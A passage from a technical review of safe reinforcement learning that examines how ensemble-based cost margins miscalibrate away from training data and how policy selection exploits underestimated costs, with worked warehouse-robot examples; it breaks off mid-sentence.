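Both terms grow as violations become rarer. A second theorem states that $\sigma_N$ is larger for a safer policy, meaning one that is less likely to move closer to a violation at each step. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the two policies being compared both eventually violate the constraint from the states in question, and that both are more likely than not to move closer to a violation at each step.

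Suppose the robot violates the constraint with a fixed probability at each step, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ is 100. The bound is about 46% if that probability is 1 in 50 and about 3,000% if it is 1 in 200. Between these cases, the actual standard error of the estimate rises from 3.5% to 9% of the true value. In absolute terms it rises only from 0.024 to 0.030, because $F$ is halved. The bound exaggerates the effect partly because its second term does not shrink as $K$ grows, although the estimate becomes exact with enough trips. Yang and colleagues prove the result for measured trips and argue that it extends to bootstrapped critics.

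In experiments on 14 simulated tasks, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every task, and the cost still spiked at the end of training. An ensemble does not solve this shortage of examples, because all its members train on the same few violations and can all predict a low cost nearby.

Yang and colleagues train a second policy to cause violations while staying close to the main one. When more than 95% of recent states are safe, this policy collects half of the data, without increasing the total, and the method reweights those samples to match the data the main policy would have collected. In most tasks the share of violating samples rose about tenfold, and in the four tasks shown the critic's errors clustered much more tightly around zero. The method had the lowest cost of the nine compared, with a return almost equal to the best. It gives up safety during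 training, because half the data can come from a policy trained to cause violations, and Yang and colleagues intend it only for simulators.

### When the margin makes the agent too cautious

A margin that raises every predicted cost can make nearly every action appear to exceed the budget. The policy then gets little guidance on which actions are safer, and it may stop trying the ones that lead to reward. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which is most conservative where its predictions are uncertain and the predicted cost is high.

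USC has a single critic and measures uncertainty by how much the critic's prediction at an input could change if the weights moved in directions that the current batch constrains only weakly. The formula has the same form as the variance in a Laplace approximation. The weight on caution grows with the logarithm of this uncertainty and doubles when the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, USC also picks the most uncertain samples and moves their predicted costs toward values interpolated from nearby samples with lower uncertainty.

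The sign in the printed loss function may be a misprint. Minimising the loss lowers the predicted cost of randomly drawn actions relative to that of the action taken, but protecting against unfamiliar actions would require raising their predicted cost.

Bethell and colleagues compared USC with DDPG, which ignores the constraint, and with a conservative critic that raises predicted costs more uniformly than USC does. Each cell in the table gives average reward and average cost. The table also lists $\chi$ for each task, presumably the cost limit.

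| Task | $\chi$ | DDPG | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

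USC had a higher reward than the conservative critic on four of the six tasks and a lower cost on five. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation Bethell and colleagues report. In their abstract, they claim about 40% fewer violations. In the body, they report a figure of nearly 40% for CarButton1, compared with DDPG. The conservative critic had a lower cost than USC on that task. If $\chi$ is the limit, USC exceeded it on four of the six tasks.

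The evidence that USC gives the policy better guidance comes from one task, CarGoal2, where the error in the slope of the predicted cost was 0.10 with USC, against 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. Unlike a uniform margin, USC provides little protection where the critic is confident but wrong. Interpolation adds a similar risk, because a narrow hazard between two safe aisles can take on the low cost of its neighbours.

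A method called ORAC explores with a lower bound on cost. Suppose that an action has a forecast cost of 28 with a spread of 5, and the budget is 25. Adding a margin of one spread raises the forecast to 33, so the robot never tries the action and may never learn whether it was within budget. Subtracting the spread gives 23, so the robot tries the action and learns whether the true cost is nearer 23 or 33, but it exceeds its budget whenever the higher figure is right. If bootstrapping has already pushed the forecast below the true cost, subtracting the spread makes the error larger.

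## Whether the estimates stay calibrated away from the training data

A margin of $\kappa\sigma$ protects the robot only if the spread $\sigma$ grows in step with the error where the robot goes next. Researchers often test this by checking whether the spread is larger where the error is larger, as Hou and colleagues did for their cost critics, but that check is not enough for a safety margin.

### Coverage and rank correlation

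Rank correlation measures how closely the ordering of inputs by spread matches their ordering by error. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true value lies within the stated interval, such as two spreads either side of the forecast. An estimate is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated confidence, so that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. A model that predicts a yes-or-no event, such as a collision, is calibrated if the event happens as often as predicted, for example on 10% of the steps to which the model assigns a probability of 10%.

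Suppose an ensemble forecasts the cost of crossing five parts of a warehouse, listed from most to least familiar. The error is the true cost minus the average forecast.

| Place | Spread | Error | Error divided by spread | Truth within two spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.006 | 0.010 | 1.7 | yes |
| Junction | 0.009 | 0.020 | 2.2 | no |
| Loading bay | 0.015 | 0.050 | 3.3 | no |
| Ramp | 0.020 | 0.090 | 4.5 | no |
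| Cold store | 0.030 | 0.160 | 5.3 | no |

The rank correlation between spread and error is 1, so larger spreads always go with larger errors. But the truth lies within two spreads of the forecast only 20% of the time, compared with about 95% if the errors were Gaussian with the spread as their standard deviation. Suppose the forecast cost for the cold store is 0.03, the spread is 0.03 and the budget is 0.1. Adding a margin of two spreads raises the forecast to 0.09, so the planner accepts the route, but the true cost is 0.19.

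Multiplying or dividing every spread by ten leaves the rank correlation at 1, so a designer cannot use that correlation to decide whether $\kappa$ should be 2 or 6. Conversely, a constant spread of 0.09 covers all five places at two spreads but does not distinguish the cold store from the main aisle, where it makes the robot needlessly cautious. Ranking is enough for choosing where to collect more data, but keeping a cost under a budget requires coverage, and in particular the true cost must rarely exceed the forecast plus the margin.

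Coverage is an average, and familiar inputs usually dominate it. If 990 of 1,000 test cases are familiar and have 96% coverage, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have none, overall coverage is still 95%. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, make the same point about calibration scores computed over a whole test set, which outliers barely affect.

### Early evidence on shifted data

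In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained networks with several uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data, for example by blurring the images or adding noise. Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best overall under shift, and about five members gave most of the benefit. This is probably the main reason ensembles became the default. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty quality. Neither result shows whether ensemble intervals are wide enough for a safety margin, because both only compare ensembles with other methods.

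Approximate Bayesian methods can also be overconfident in the gap between two clusters of training data, where an exact posterior becomes more uncertain. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for networks with one hidden layer, variational inference with independent Gaussians and Monte Carlo dropout are limited in how far they can raise the uncertainty in such a gap. Deeper networks can in principle do better, but in the experiments their uncertainty in the gap was often still too low. If a robot has practised at walking pace and at full speed, a safety margin based on either method could be too thin at the speeds in between.

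A closer approximation of the posterior does not always help. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that the resulting networks did worse than ordinary ones on corrupted images. The paper traces this to input directions that never vary in training. Suppose one pixel of a robot's camera is always black. The training data then don't constrain the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior is the same as their prior and their sampled values are random. When glare lights up the pixel, those weights add noise to every prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero, so the glare does little harm.

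### Why calibration in the tails depends on extrapolation

On real data nobody knows the true probability at an unfamiliar input. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own data. Each point lies in the plane and belongs to one of two classes, with probabilities that depend only on its distance $r$ from the centre. A cost model that predicts whether a step ends in a collision does the same kind of two-class prediction.

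One study compared four neural network methods with two methods that don't use networks, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model. The neural network methods were a plain ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities. The mixture model estimates how the data are distributed, so it can recognise regions with few points. The training sets had between 250 and 10,000 points. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful, and they generally improved with more data. In the tails, where data were sparse, they were calibrated only where their extrapolations happened to match the true probability.

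The published settings make it possible to see why. In the second of the two main data sets, the true log-odds of class 1 are

$$\ln 8 - \frac{r}{4},$$

a straight line in the distance. The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so far from the data the log-odds of any such network also become a straight line along any direction. The networks matched the true probability almost perfectly in this tail. In the first data set, the true log-odds are $2\ln r - r/3$ plus a constant. The logarithm bends the curve, and the networks' estimates were first too low and then too high.

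The Gaussian process and the mixture model moved towards 50% in both tails, as one would expect of methods that fall back on a neutral prior away from the training data. This worsened their calibration scores in the tail of the second data set, where the outcome was nearly certain. A calibration score penalizes such caution like any other error. For a robot, however, assigning a 50% chance of collision to a safe place leads only to a detour, whereas a robot that assigns almost no chance to a dangerous place may collide.

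Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000, while nearly all training points lay within about 30. The networks gave extreme probabilities at these distant points with almost no spread, partly because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose three networks give log-odds of −6, −10 and −16 for a collision in an unexplored aisle, which correspond to probabilities of 0.25%, 0.005% and 0.00001%. The standard deviation is about 4 in log-odds but only about 0.1 percentage points in probability. A margin based on the spread of the probabilities would be almost zero, even though the networks had no training data from that aisle.

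In a further test, both classes came from the same distribution, so the correct probability was 50% everywhere. The two kinds of ensemble and dropout gave probabilities far from the data that varied greatly with direction and with training settings such as network size. The evidential network could reach 50% with suitable settings, but its reported uncertainty stayed near zero. The Gaussian process kept the probability near 50%, but as data accumulated, its fitted output variance shrank towards zero and its uncertainty vanished everywhere. Only the mixture model combined the right probability with high uncertainty. In some runs but not all, replacing ReLU units with a bounded function raised the uncertainty far from the data without reducing accuracy.

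The three data sets are small, artificial and two-dimensional, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from them. However, the extrapolation argument does not depend on the details of the data and applies to any ReLU network far enough from its training points.

Forecasts of distances or positions have no such ceiling, so the spread of an ensemble can keep growing away from the data, but it may grow too slowly. Suppose a robot's braking distance in metres is half the square of its speed in metres per second, and all its data come from speeds up to 1 m/s. Beyond that speed, each network extrapolates along a straight line with a slope of about 1, and the slopes differ between networks with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 2 m/s the average forecast is 1.5 m, the true distance is 2 m and the spread is 0.1 m, so the error is five times the spread. At 3 m/s the forecast is 2.5 m,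 the true distance is 4.5 m and the spread is 0.2 m, so the error is ten times the spread. The rank correlation between spread and error is perfect, but the number by which the robot must multiply the spread to cover the error rises with its speed.

### Plain and Bayesian ensembles on unfamiliar data

Jordahn and colleagues also measured calibration when they compared plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. They used the expected calibration error, which for classification sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed frequency. On data like the training data, larger plain ensembles always predicted better but were not always better calibrated.

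| Networks in the ensemble | Calibration error, images in 100 classes | Calibration error, molecule energies | Average prediction error, molecule energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.134 | 5.5 |

Averaging can cause this miscalibration. If each network is calibrated but the networks disagree, the averaged probabilities are less extreme but more accurate than the individual ones, so the ensemble is underconfident. If that is the cause here, the error is on the safe side. Whatever the cause, a multiplier tuned for an ensemble of five may not suit an ensemble of twenty.

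Jordahn and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of house numbers shown to networks trained to recognise animals and vehicles, and scored how often an unfamiliar input received higher uncertainty than a familiar one. This score depends only on how the uncertainties rank, so it would be the same if every uncertainty were a hundred times smaller. The Bayesian ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data, but this result does not establish that their intervals are wide enough there.

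The extra width of the Bayesian distributions seems to explain part of their weaker results on familiar data. When Jordahn and colleagues reduced it on two image data sets, predictions for familiar images improved in nearly every case.

### Scoring epistemic uncertainty directly

Ordinary calibration concerns the average forecast and ignores the disagreement around it. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for the disagreement itself. Take all the inputs at which an ensemble's members give the same set of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and let $r$ be the frequency with which the event happens at those inputs. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, for every such set,

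$$\frac1M\sum_m (r-p_m)^2 \;=\; \frac1M\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2 ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities. The left side is the members' average squared error and the right side is the variance that the ensemble reports.

The left side always equals the right side plus $(r-\bar p)^2$, so the two are equal only when the average forecast is exactly right, whatever the variance. The condition tests the average forecast and not the spread, so it is not the property a safety margin needs. Hoarau proves that, as a consequence, the spread of an epistemically calibrated ensemble carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean contains.

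Suppose a shortcut has a true collision probability of 12%. One ensemble forecasts 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 26%, which average 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. A second ensemble also averages 6%, but its standard deviation is 1%. The squared gap between the average forecast and the true probability is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$ for both. Adding a margin of one standard deviation raises the first ensemble's forecast to 16%, above the true probability, and the second's to 7%, below it. Hoarau's score would not distinguish the two ensembles, although only the first one's margin covers the true risk.

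The score can still help find shared errors in the average forecast, because it checks each pattern of member predictions separately instead of pooling all inputs with the same average. On an artificial problem with two overlapping Gaussian classes, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated, since it correctly assumed a straight boundary between the classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Hoarau turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, the same method came second to last among the methods the score was designed for. Monte Carlo dropout and its relative DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units, did well there. The reversal fits the tail results of Grefsrud and colleagues, in that each method was well calibrated where its built-in assumptions matched the data. Hoarau's main experiments vary the noise and the amount of training data, but not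 how far the test inputs lie from that data, so they provide little evidence about calibration under shift.

### Fitting a correction on held-out data

If intervals are too narrow, the designer can widen them using data held out from training. In the simplest version, the designer computes the ratio of error to spread for each held-out case and chooses a multiplier at least as large as 95% of the ratios. In the warehouse example, suppose the held-out data come from the main aisle, the junction and the loading bay, with ratios of 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3. A multiplier of 3.4 covers all three.

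The recalibration method by Kuleshov and colleagues corrects every confidence level at once. For each held-out case, it records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If only 80% of outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as 80% and uses a higher one for 95%.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) applied recalibration to agents that plan with a learned model in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they report consistent improvements in planning, exploration and the amount of data needed. On HalfCheetah, the recalibrated agent reached the best performance at the time with half as many samples as the leading method. The gains were in reward and data efficiency, and the experiments did not impose a cost budget. The setting also favours recalibration, because the agent keeps collecting data under its current policy and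 can refit the correction on each new batch.

A single correction factor may not suit familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the reason. An ensemble can overestimate the noise in familiar places while its members disagree too little in unfamiliar ones. Widening everything makes the forecasts for familiar places even more cautious, and narrowing everything makes the forecasts for unfamiliar places more overconfident. Heiss and colleagues therefore fit two constants on held-out data. If $f_m(x)$ are the outputs of member $m$ before they become probabilities (the log-odds, when there are two classes) and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, the corrected outputs are

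$$\frac{1}{c_1}\Big(\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)\Big).$$

The constant $c_1$ makes every member's forecast more or less extreme, and $c_2$ stretches the disagreement between members, so $c_2$ changes their average probability mainly where they differ. For example, with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, three members that give log-odds of −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9 for a collision in a familiar aisle would have their average probability rise from 11.9% to 12.2%. In an unfamiliar aisle where they give −4, −2 and 0, it would rise from 21% to 37%.

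On six text classification tasks, Heiss and colleagues report up to 15% lower negative log-likelihood, which penalizes assigning low probability to the correct label, than other calibration methods. An ensemble of 5 networks with their correction sometimes beat an ensemble of 50 with a single correction factor. They demonstrate the benefit away from the training data on small artificial problems. In practice, $c_2$ is determined mainly by the few held-out cases where members disagree, and it carries over to new inputs only if the members disagree there in the same proportion to their error. Scaling the disagreement also doesn't correct for any error that the members share.

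### The correction on omitted materials

In the warehouse example, a multiplier of 3.4 covers the error in the aisle, the junction and the bay, but not on the ramp or in the cold store. It gives a margin of 0.068 on the ramp, where the error is 0.090, and 0.102 in the cold store, where the error is 0.160. Held-out data can correct the ratio of error to spread only for the kinds of places the data come from.

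Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, ran this experiment with materials. They trained graph neural networks to predict two properties of crystals, formation energy and bandgap (which determines how well a material conducts electricity). In one version, they excluded every compound containing fluorine from the training data, about 1,100 compounds, and in another every compound containing iron, about 800. The training sets had more than 56,000 other compounds. They tested the networks on the excluded compounds and on held-out compounds like those in the training data.

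| Property and omitted element | Average error, familiar compounds | Average error, omitted compounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 | 30 |
| Formation energy, iron | 0.037 | 0.064 | 1.7 |
| Bandgap, fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 | 9 |
| Bandgap, iron | 0.155 | 0.171 | 1.1 |

For the uncertainty, Dale and colleagues used the standard deviation of five networks with different random seeds and, separately, of many slightly perturbed copies of one network. They then fitted a correction on the familiar held-out compounds. One version replaced the spread $\sigma$ with $a\sigma+b$ and chose $a$ and $b$ to minimise

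$$\sum_i \ln\,(a\sigma_i+b)^2 + \frac{R_i^2}{(a\sigma_i+b)^2},$$

where $R_i$ is the error on compound $i$. Apart from a factor of two, this is the Gaussian loss that trains the members of a deep ensemble. The other version was a small neural network that took the prediction and its spread as inputs and returned a corrected spread.

When fluorine was left out of the formation-energy data, the corrected spread needed to be about 30 times as large on fluorine compounds as on familiar ones to maintain coverage, but it was smaller. In the plots, the five-network ensemble's error bars on fluorine compounds were too short to reach the true values, with or without correction. The perturbed copies gave longer bars, which came closer to the true values on fluorine compounds but were needlessly long on familiar ones. Their length depends on a threshold for how much worse a perturbed network may fit,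 and Dale and colleagues know of no rule for choosing it.

The correction improved calibration on the omitted compounds in some cases but not others. For formation energy, the neural network version removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the linear version worked slightly better on the fluorine compounds. For the bandgap, the linear version failed on familiar compounds because the errors were not Gaussian, yet it still improved calibration on the omitted ones. In other cases, calibration improved on familiar compounds and worsened on omitted ones. Dale and colleagues conclude that a correction fitted on familiar data can make the estimates worse on other data. Their calibration measure compares the overall distribution of uncertainties with a distribution of errors, so it can give a good score even when the wrong compounds have the wide intervals.

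They also used the uncertainty to choose which omitted compounds to add to the training data, starting with the most uncertain. With fluorine, random choice did as well or better until the networks had been trained on about 20% of the available compounds. The linear correction made almost no difference to these results, because multiplying the spread by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the order of the compounds, and so cannot fix a poor ranking. The ranking was of little use on the compounds where it was most needed. Random forests and boosted trees, which are not neural networks, showed a similar pattern, so the problem probably lies partly in the data.

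Conformal prediction, which also sets its intervals from held-out errors, makes the same demand that the new cases resemble the held-out ones.

### Where ensembles do well

The iron compounds are the favourable case. The average error rose by 70% for formation energy and 10% for the bandgap, although the networks had never seen a compound with iron. Dale and colleagues chose iron as a control because earlier work found that these networks could predict iron compounds from the other elements. An interval somewhat too wide on familiar compounds would still cover most of the iron ones. For formation energy, the uncorrected and linearly corrected five-network ensembles were also slightly better than random choice at picking which iron compounds to learn from, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

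The other successes look similar, in that what the networks had learned from the training data still largely held for the new inputs. The errors therefore grew moderately, and a modest margin could cover them without the ensemble having to raise its spread thirtyfold. The networks of Grefsrud and colleagues were accurate in the tail where the true log-odds continued in a straight line, as the networks' own log-odds do. Ovadia and colleagues found ensembles to be the best method on corrupted images, but those images still showed the same kinds of objects, and even there calibration declined as the corruption grew.

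A robot that extends its range in small steps may be in this position, because each new stretch of floor resembles the last and the designer can refit the multiplier on fresh data before the robot goes further. A robot that moves straight from dry aisles to an icy loading dock is closer to the fluorine case. Which case applies depends on how the floor behaves, and the designer can't tell that from the spread alone. An engineer who knows the site can judge it, or the designer can measure it with a few cautious trials at the new place.

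In all of these studies, the researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs without regard to where the margin was too small. A policy that maximises reward subject to the margin influences which inputs it encounters, and can favour those where the margin is too small.

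## Why choosing the best policy makes the margin fail more often

A planner computes a forecast and a margin for many policies, then picks one that looks good by those numbers. This selection makes the margin fail more often, even if each forecast is right on average.

### The best of several noisy estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than expected on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

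Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true values and $\hat v_i$ the estimates. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j .$$

The first inequality holds because $v_j$ is the largest true value, and the second because $\hat v_{i^*}$ is the largest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and $j$ does not depend on them, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The proof does not require the errors to be Gaussian or independent.

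The size of the effect depends on how hard the options are to tell apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and if they are −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for these cases, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported as the options move further apart. Errors that the options share also reduce the effect, because when all the estimates are too high or too low together, picking the highest does not favour one that was overestimated more than the others.

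### From the best estimate to a budget

A planner with a cost budget $d$ accepts policies whose predicted cost plus $\kappa$ times the spread is at most $d$, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the curse to this kind of test. A policy passes more easily when the model underestimates its cost, so the policies that pass tend to be those whose cost the model underestimates.

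Selection can make a forecast too optimistic even with a single candidate. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) gives that name to the overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an option because its estimate clears a threshold. Suppose a policy's true cost is 30, the budget is 25, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 5, and there is no margin. The policy passes only if the forecast is at least 5 too low, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, its forecast averages 22.4.

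Maximizing reward probably adds to this. A warehouse robot that moves faster earns more reward but also collides more, so the accepted policy with the highest reward is often a fast one. A fast policy may have passed only because the model badly underestimated its cost.

### One policy or all of them at once

Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the spread equals their true standard deviation. With $\kappa = 1.64$, the margin covers the error for 95% of policies fixed in advance. This is pointwise validity, the weaker guarantee described in the first section. If the planner compares 1,000 policies with independent errors, the margin is too small for about 50 of them, and the chance that it is large enough for all 1,000 is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$.

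A certified bound is uniformly valid, which here means that with probability 95% the margin covers the errors of all candidates at once. For $K$ independent Gaussian errors this requires $\Phi(\kappa)^K = 0.95$, where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $\kappa$.

| Number of policies $K$ | Multiplier $\kappa$ needed | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0 |
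| 10 | 2.57 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.32 | 5.26 |

The last column follows from the shape of the Gaussian tail. For large $\kappa$, an error exceeds $\kappa$ standard deviations with probability close to $e^{-\kappa^2/2}/(\kappa\sqrt{2\pi})$. Setting $\kappa = c\sqrt{2\ln K}$ and multiplying by $K$ gives the expected number of policies whose margin is too small:

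$$\frac{K^{\,1-c^2}}{\kappa\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

If $c$ is below 1, this number grows without limit as $K$ increases, and at least one margin almost certainly fails. If $c$ is 1 or more, it shrinks towards zero. The multiplier therefore has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

This growth is slow, and a designer can allow for it whether or not the errors are independent. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $K$ policies shows that $\kappa = \sqrt{2\ln(K/2\delta)}$ is enough for confidence $1-\delta$. For 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 4.29, compared with 3.88 if the errors are independent.

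Kim and Jang use the same sum in a guarantee that needs no Gaussian assumption. They accept a policy if the share of its $n$ sampled costs above the budget is at most $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 samples per policy and 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding the budget is at most 1.4 percentage points above $\varepsilon$ for one policy, and at most 2.3 points above it for 1,000 policies at once. The guarantee requires samples from the true cost distribution. If the trips are simulated in a learned model, the bound accounts for sampling noise but not for the model's error.

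A neural network policy has continuous weights, so there is no list of $K$ candidates. Policies with nearly equal weights have nearly equal errors, so the relevant count is an effective $K$, which the designer does not know. In the improved Gaussian process bound from the first section, $R\sqrt{2(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$, the information gain $\Gamma$ plays the role that $\ln K$ plays here. There is no accepted value for this term for neural networks.

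### A thousand policies over budget

So far the spread has equalled the true standard deviation of the error. Selection causes a different problem when the spread is too small for a few policies. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, each with a true cost of 30, and the budget is 25, so the planner should reject all of them. Every forecast has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5. The ensemble's spread is correctly 5 for 990 policies, but it is 1 for the other ten because the networks share most of their error there.

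At $\kappa = 1.64$, a policy with an accurate spread passes if its forecast is at most 25 − 8.2 = 16.8, which is 2.64 standard deviations below the truth and has a probability of 0.41%. A policy with an understated spread passes if its forecast is at most 23.36, which is 1.33 standard deviations below the truth and has a probability of 9.2%. Multiplying these probabilities by 990 and 10, respectively, gives the row for 1.64 in the table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

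| $\kappa$ | Expected passes among the 990 | Expected passes among the ten | Share from the ten | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157 | 1.6 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1.64 | 4.1 | 0.92 | 18% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 95% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.23 | nearly 100% | 21% |

Raising the multiplier from 1.64 to 3 cuts the expected number of unsafe policies that pass from about 5 to about 0.6. Almost all of the improvement comes from the 990 policies with the correct spread. Most of those that still pass come from the ten whose spread is too small, though these are only 1% of the candidates. If all 1,000 policies had reported a spread of 5, the chance that any passed at $\kappa = 3$ would have been 3% instead of 45%. To lower the chance of passing to 0.41% for each of the ten, which is the others' chance at 1.64, the designer would need a multiplier of 8.2. That would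 add 41 to the forecasts of the other policies, and the robot would stay parked.

The example contains no safe policies. In a real search, an unsafe policy that passes does harm only if the planner prefers it to the safe ones. If the unsafe policies earn more reward, a single pass is enough to cause harm, so the last column matters more than the averages. The example also treats the errors as independent. If the policies share stretches of floor, and so share errors, the expected number of passes stays the same, but the passes cluster and the chance of at least one falls. The ten policies also have the same true error as the rest, which is optimistic because networks are often most wrong where they wrongly agree. If the error of those ten had a standard deviation of 10, about 2.1 of them would pass at $\kappa = 3$.

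The 95% depends heavily on the Gaussian tail. With a heavier-tailed error of the same standard deviation (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), about 10 policies pass at $\kappa = 1.64$, 5% of them from the ten, and about 3.4 pass at $\kappa = 3$, 10% of them from the ten. The share still rises with the multiplier, but by much less, because large errors now let policies outside the ten through as well. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such tails. On two simulated robot tasks, it found that a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation underestimated the violation rates of trained policies by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million. Those measurements concern how cost varies from trip to trip, which need not resemble forecast error.

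### What a gradient does with the margin

Deep methods rarely list candidate policies. Instead, each gradient step on the policy's weights raises predicted reward and, where the constraint binds, lowers predicted cost plus $\kappa\sigma$. The gradient of $\kappa\sigma$ moves the policy towards actions on which the networks' predictions agree.

Networks can agree in a state because they have plenty of good data there, and the designer wants the robot steered towards such states. They can also agree because they make the same mistake. The gradient depends only on the networks' outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that models built on shared data and shared internal representations can fail together, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

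Three routes through the warehouse show how these effects combine, with a budget of 25.

| Route | True cost | Forecast | Spread | Forecast plus margin, $\kappa = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar aisle | 24 | 24 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Ramp, where all networks are 8 too low | 30 | 22 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| New aisle | 22 | 22 | 4 | 34 |

Without a margin, the planner accepts all three routes. With $\kappa = 3$, it accepts only the ramp, the one route that actually exceeds the budget. No value of $\kappa$ ranks the familiar aisle ahead of the ramp, because their spreads are equal and the ramp has the lower forecast.

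A low spread does not always mean that there is data nearby. Lu and colleagues found that the penalties that work best follow the model's error more than the distance from the data, and can be low far from any data. This helps when the model generalises well, because the policy can use what the model has learned, but it also means that the penalty does not by itself keep the policy near the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which aggressive optimisation moves the policy away from the region where the estimates are reliable, the estimates get worse, and the optimiser has more error to exploit.

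Gradient descent also searches far more efficiently than comparing random candidates. Suppose that, near the current policy, the forecast error is a linear function of the policy's $d$ weights, with independent random slopes of standard deviation $s$. A change of length $r$ in a random direction produces an error of about $rs$, and a well-calibrated ensemble has a spread of $rs$. If the change is instead in the direction where error alone makes the forecast fall fastest, the error is about $rs\sqrt d$, but the spread is still $rs$. With 10,000 weights, the margin would need a multiplier of about 100 to cover that direction. Real gradient steps also follow the true cost and the reward, and the slopes are surely correlated, so the actual error is only part of this. But a multiplier that looks generous for a few random policies may be far too small for the policy gradient descent finds.

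### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that selection does no harm if the uncertainty is right. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) recounts that the statistician Dawid made this argument in 1994. The posterior distribution for a policy's cost is already conditional on all the data, so it is the same whether the designer chose the policy by looking at those data or fixed it beforehand.

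Let $D$ be the data and $\hat\pi(D)$ the policy that the planner picks after seeing them. Suppose it only picks policies whose posterior probability of exceeding the budget is at most $\delta$. Then

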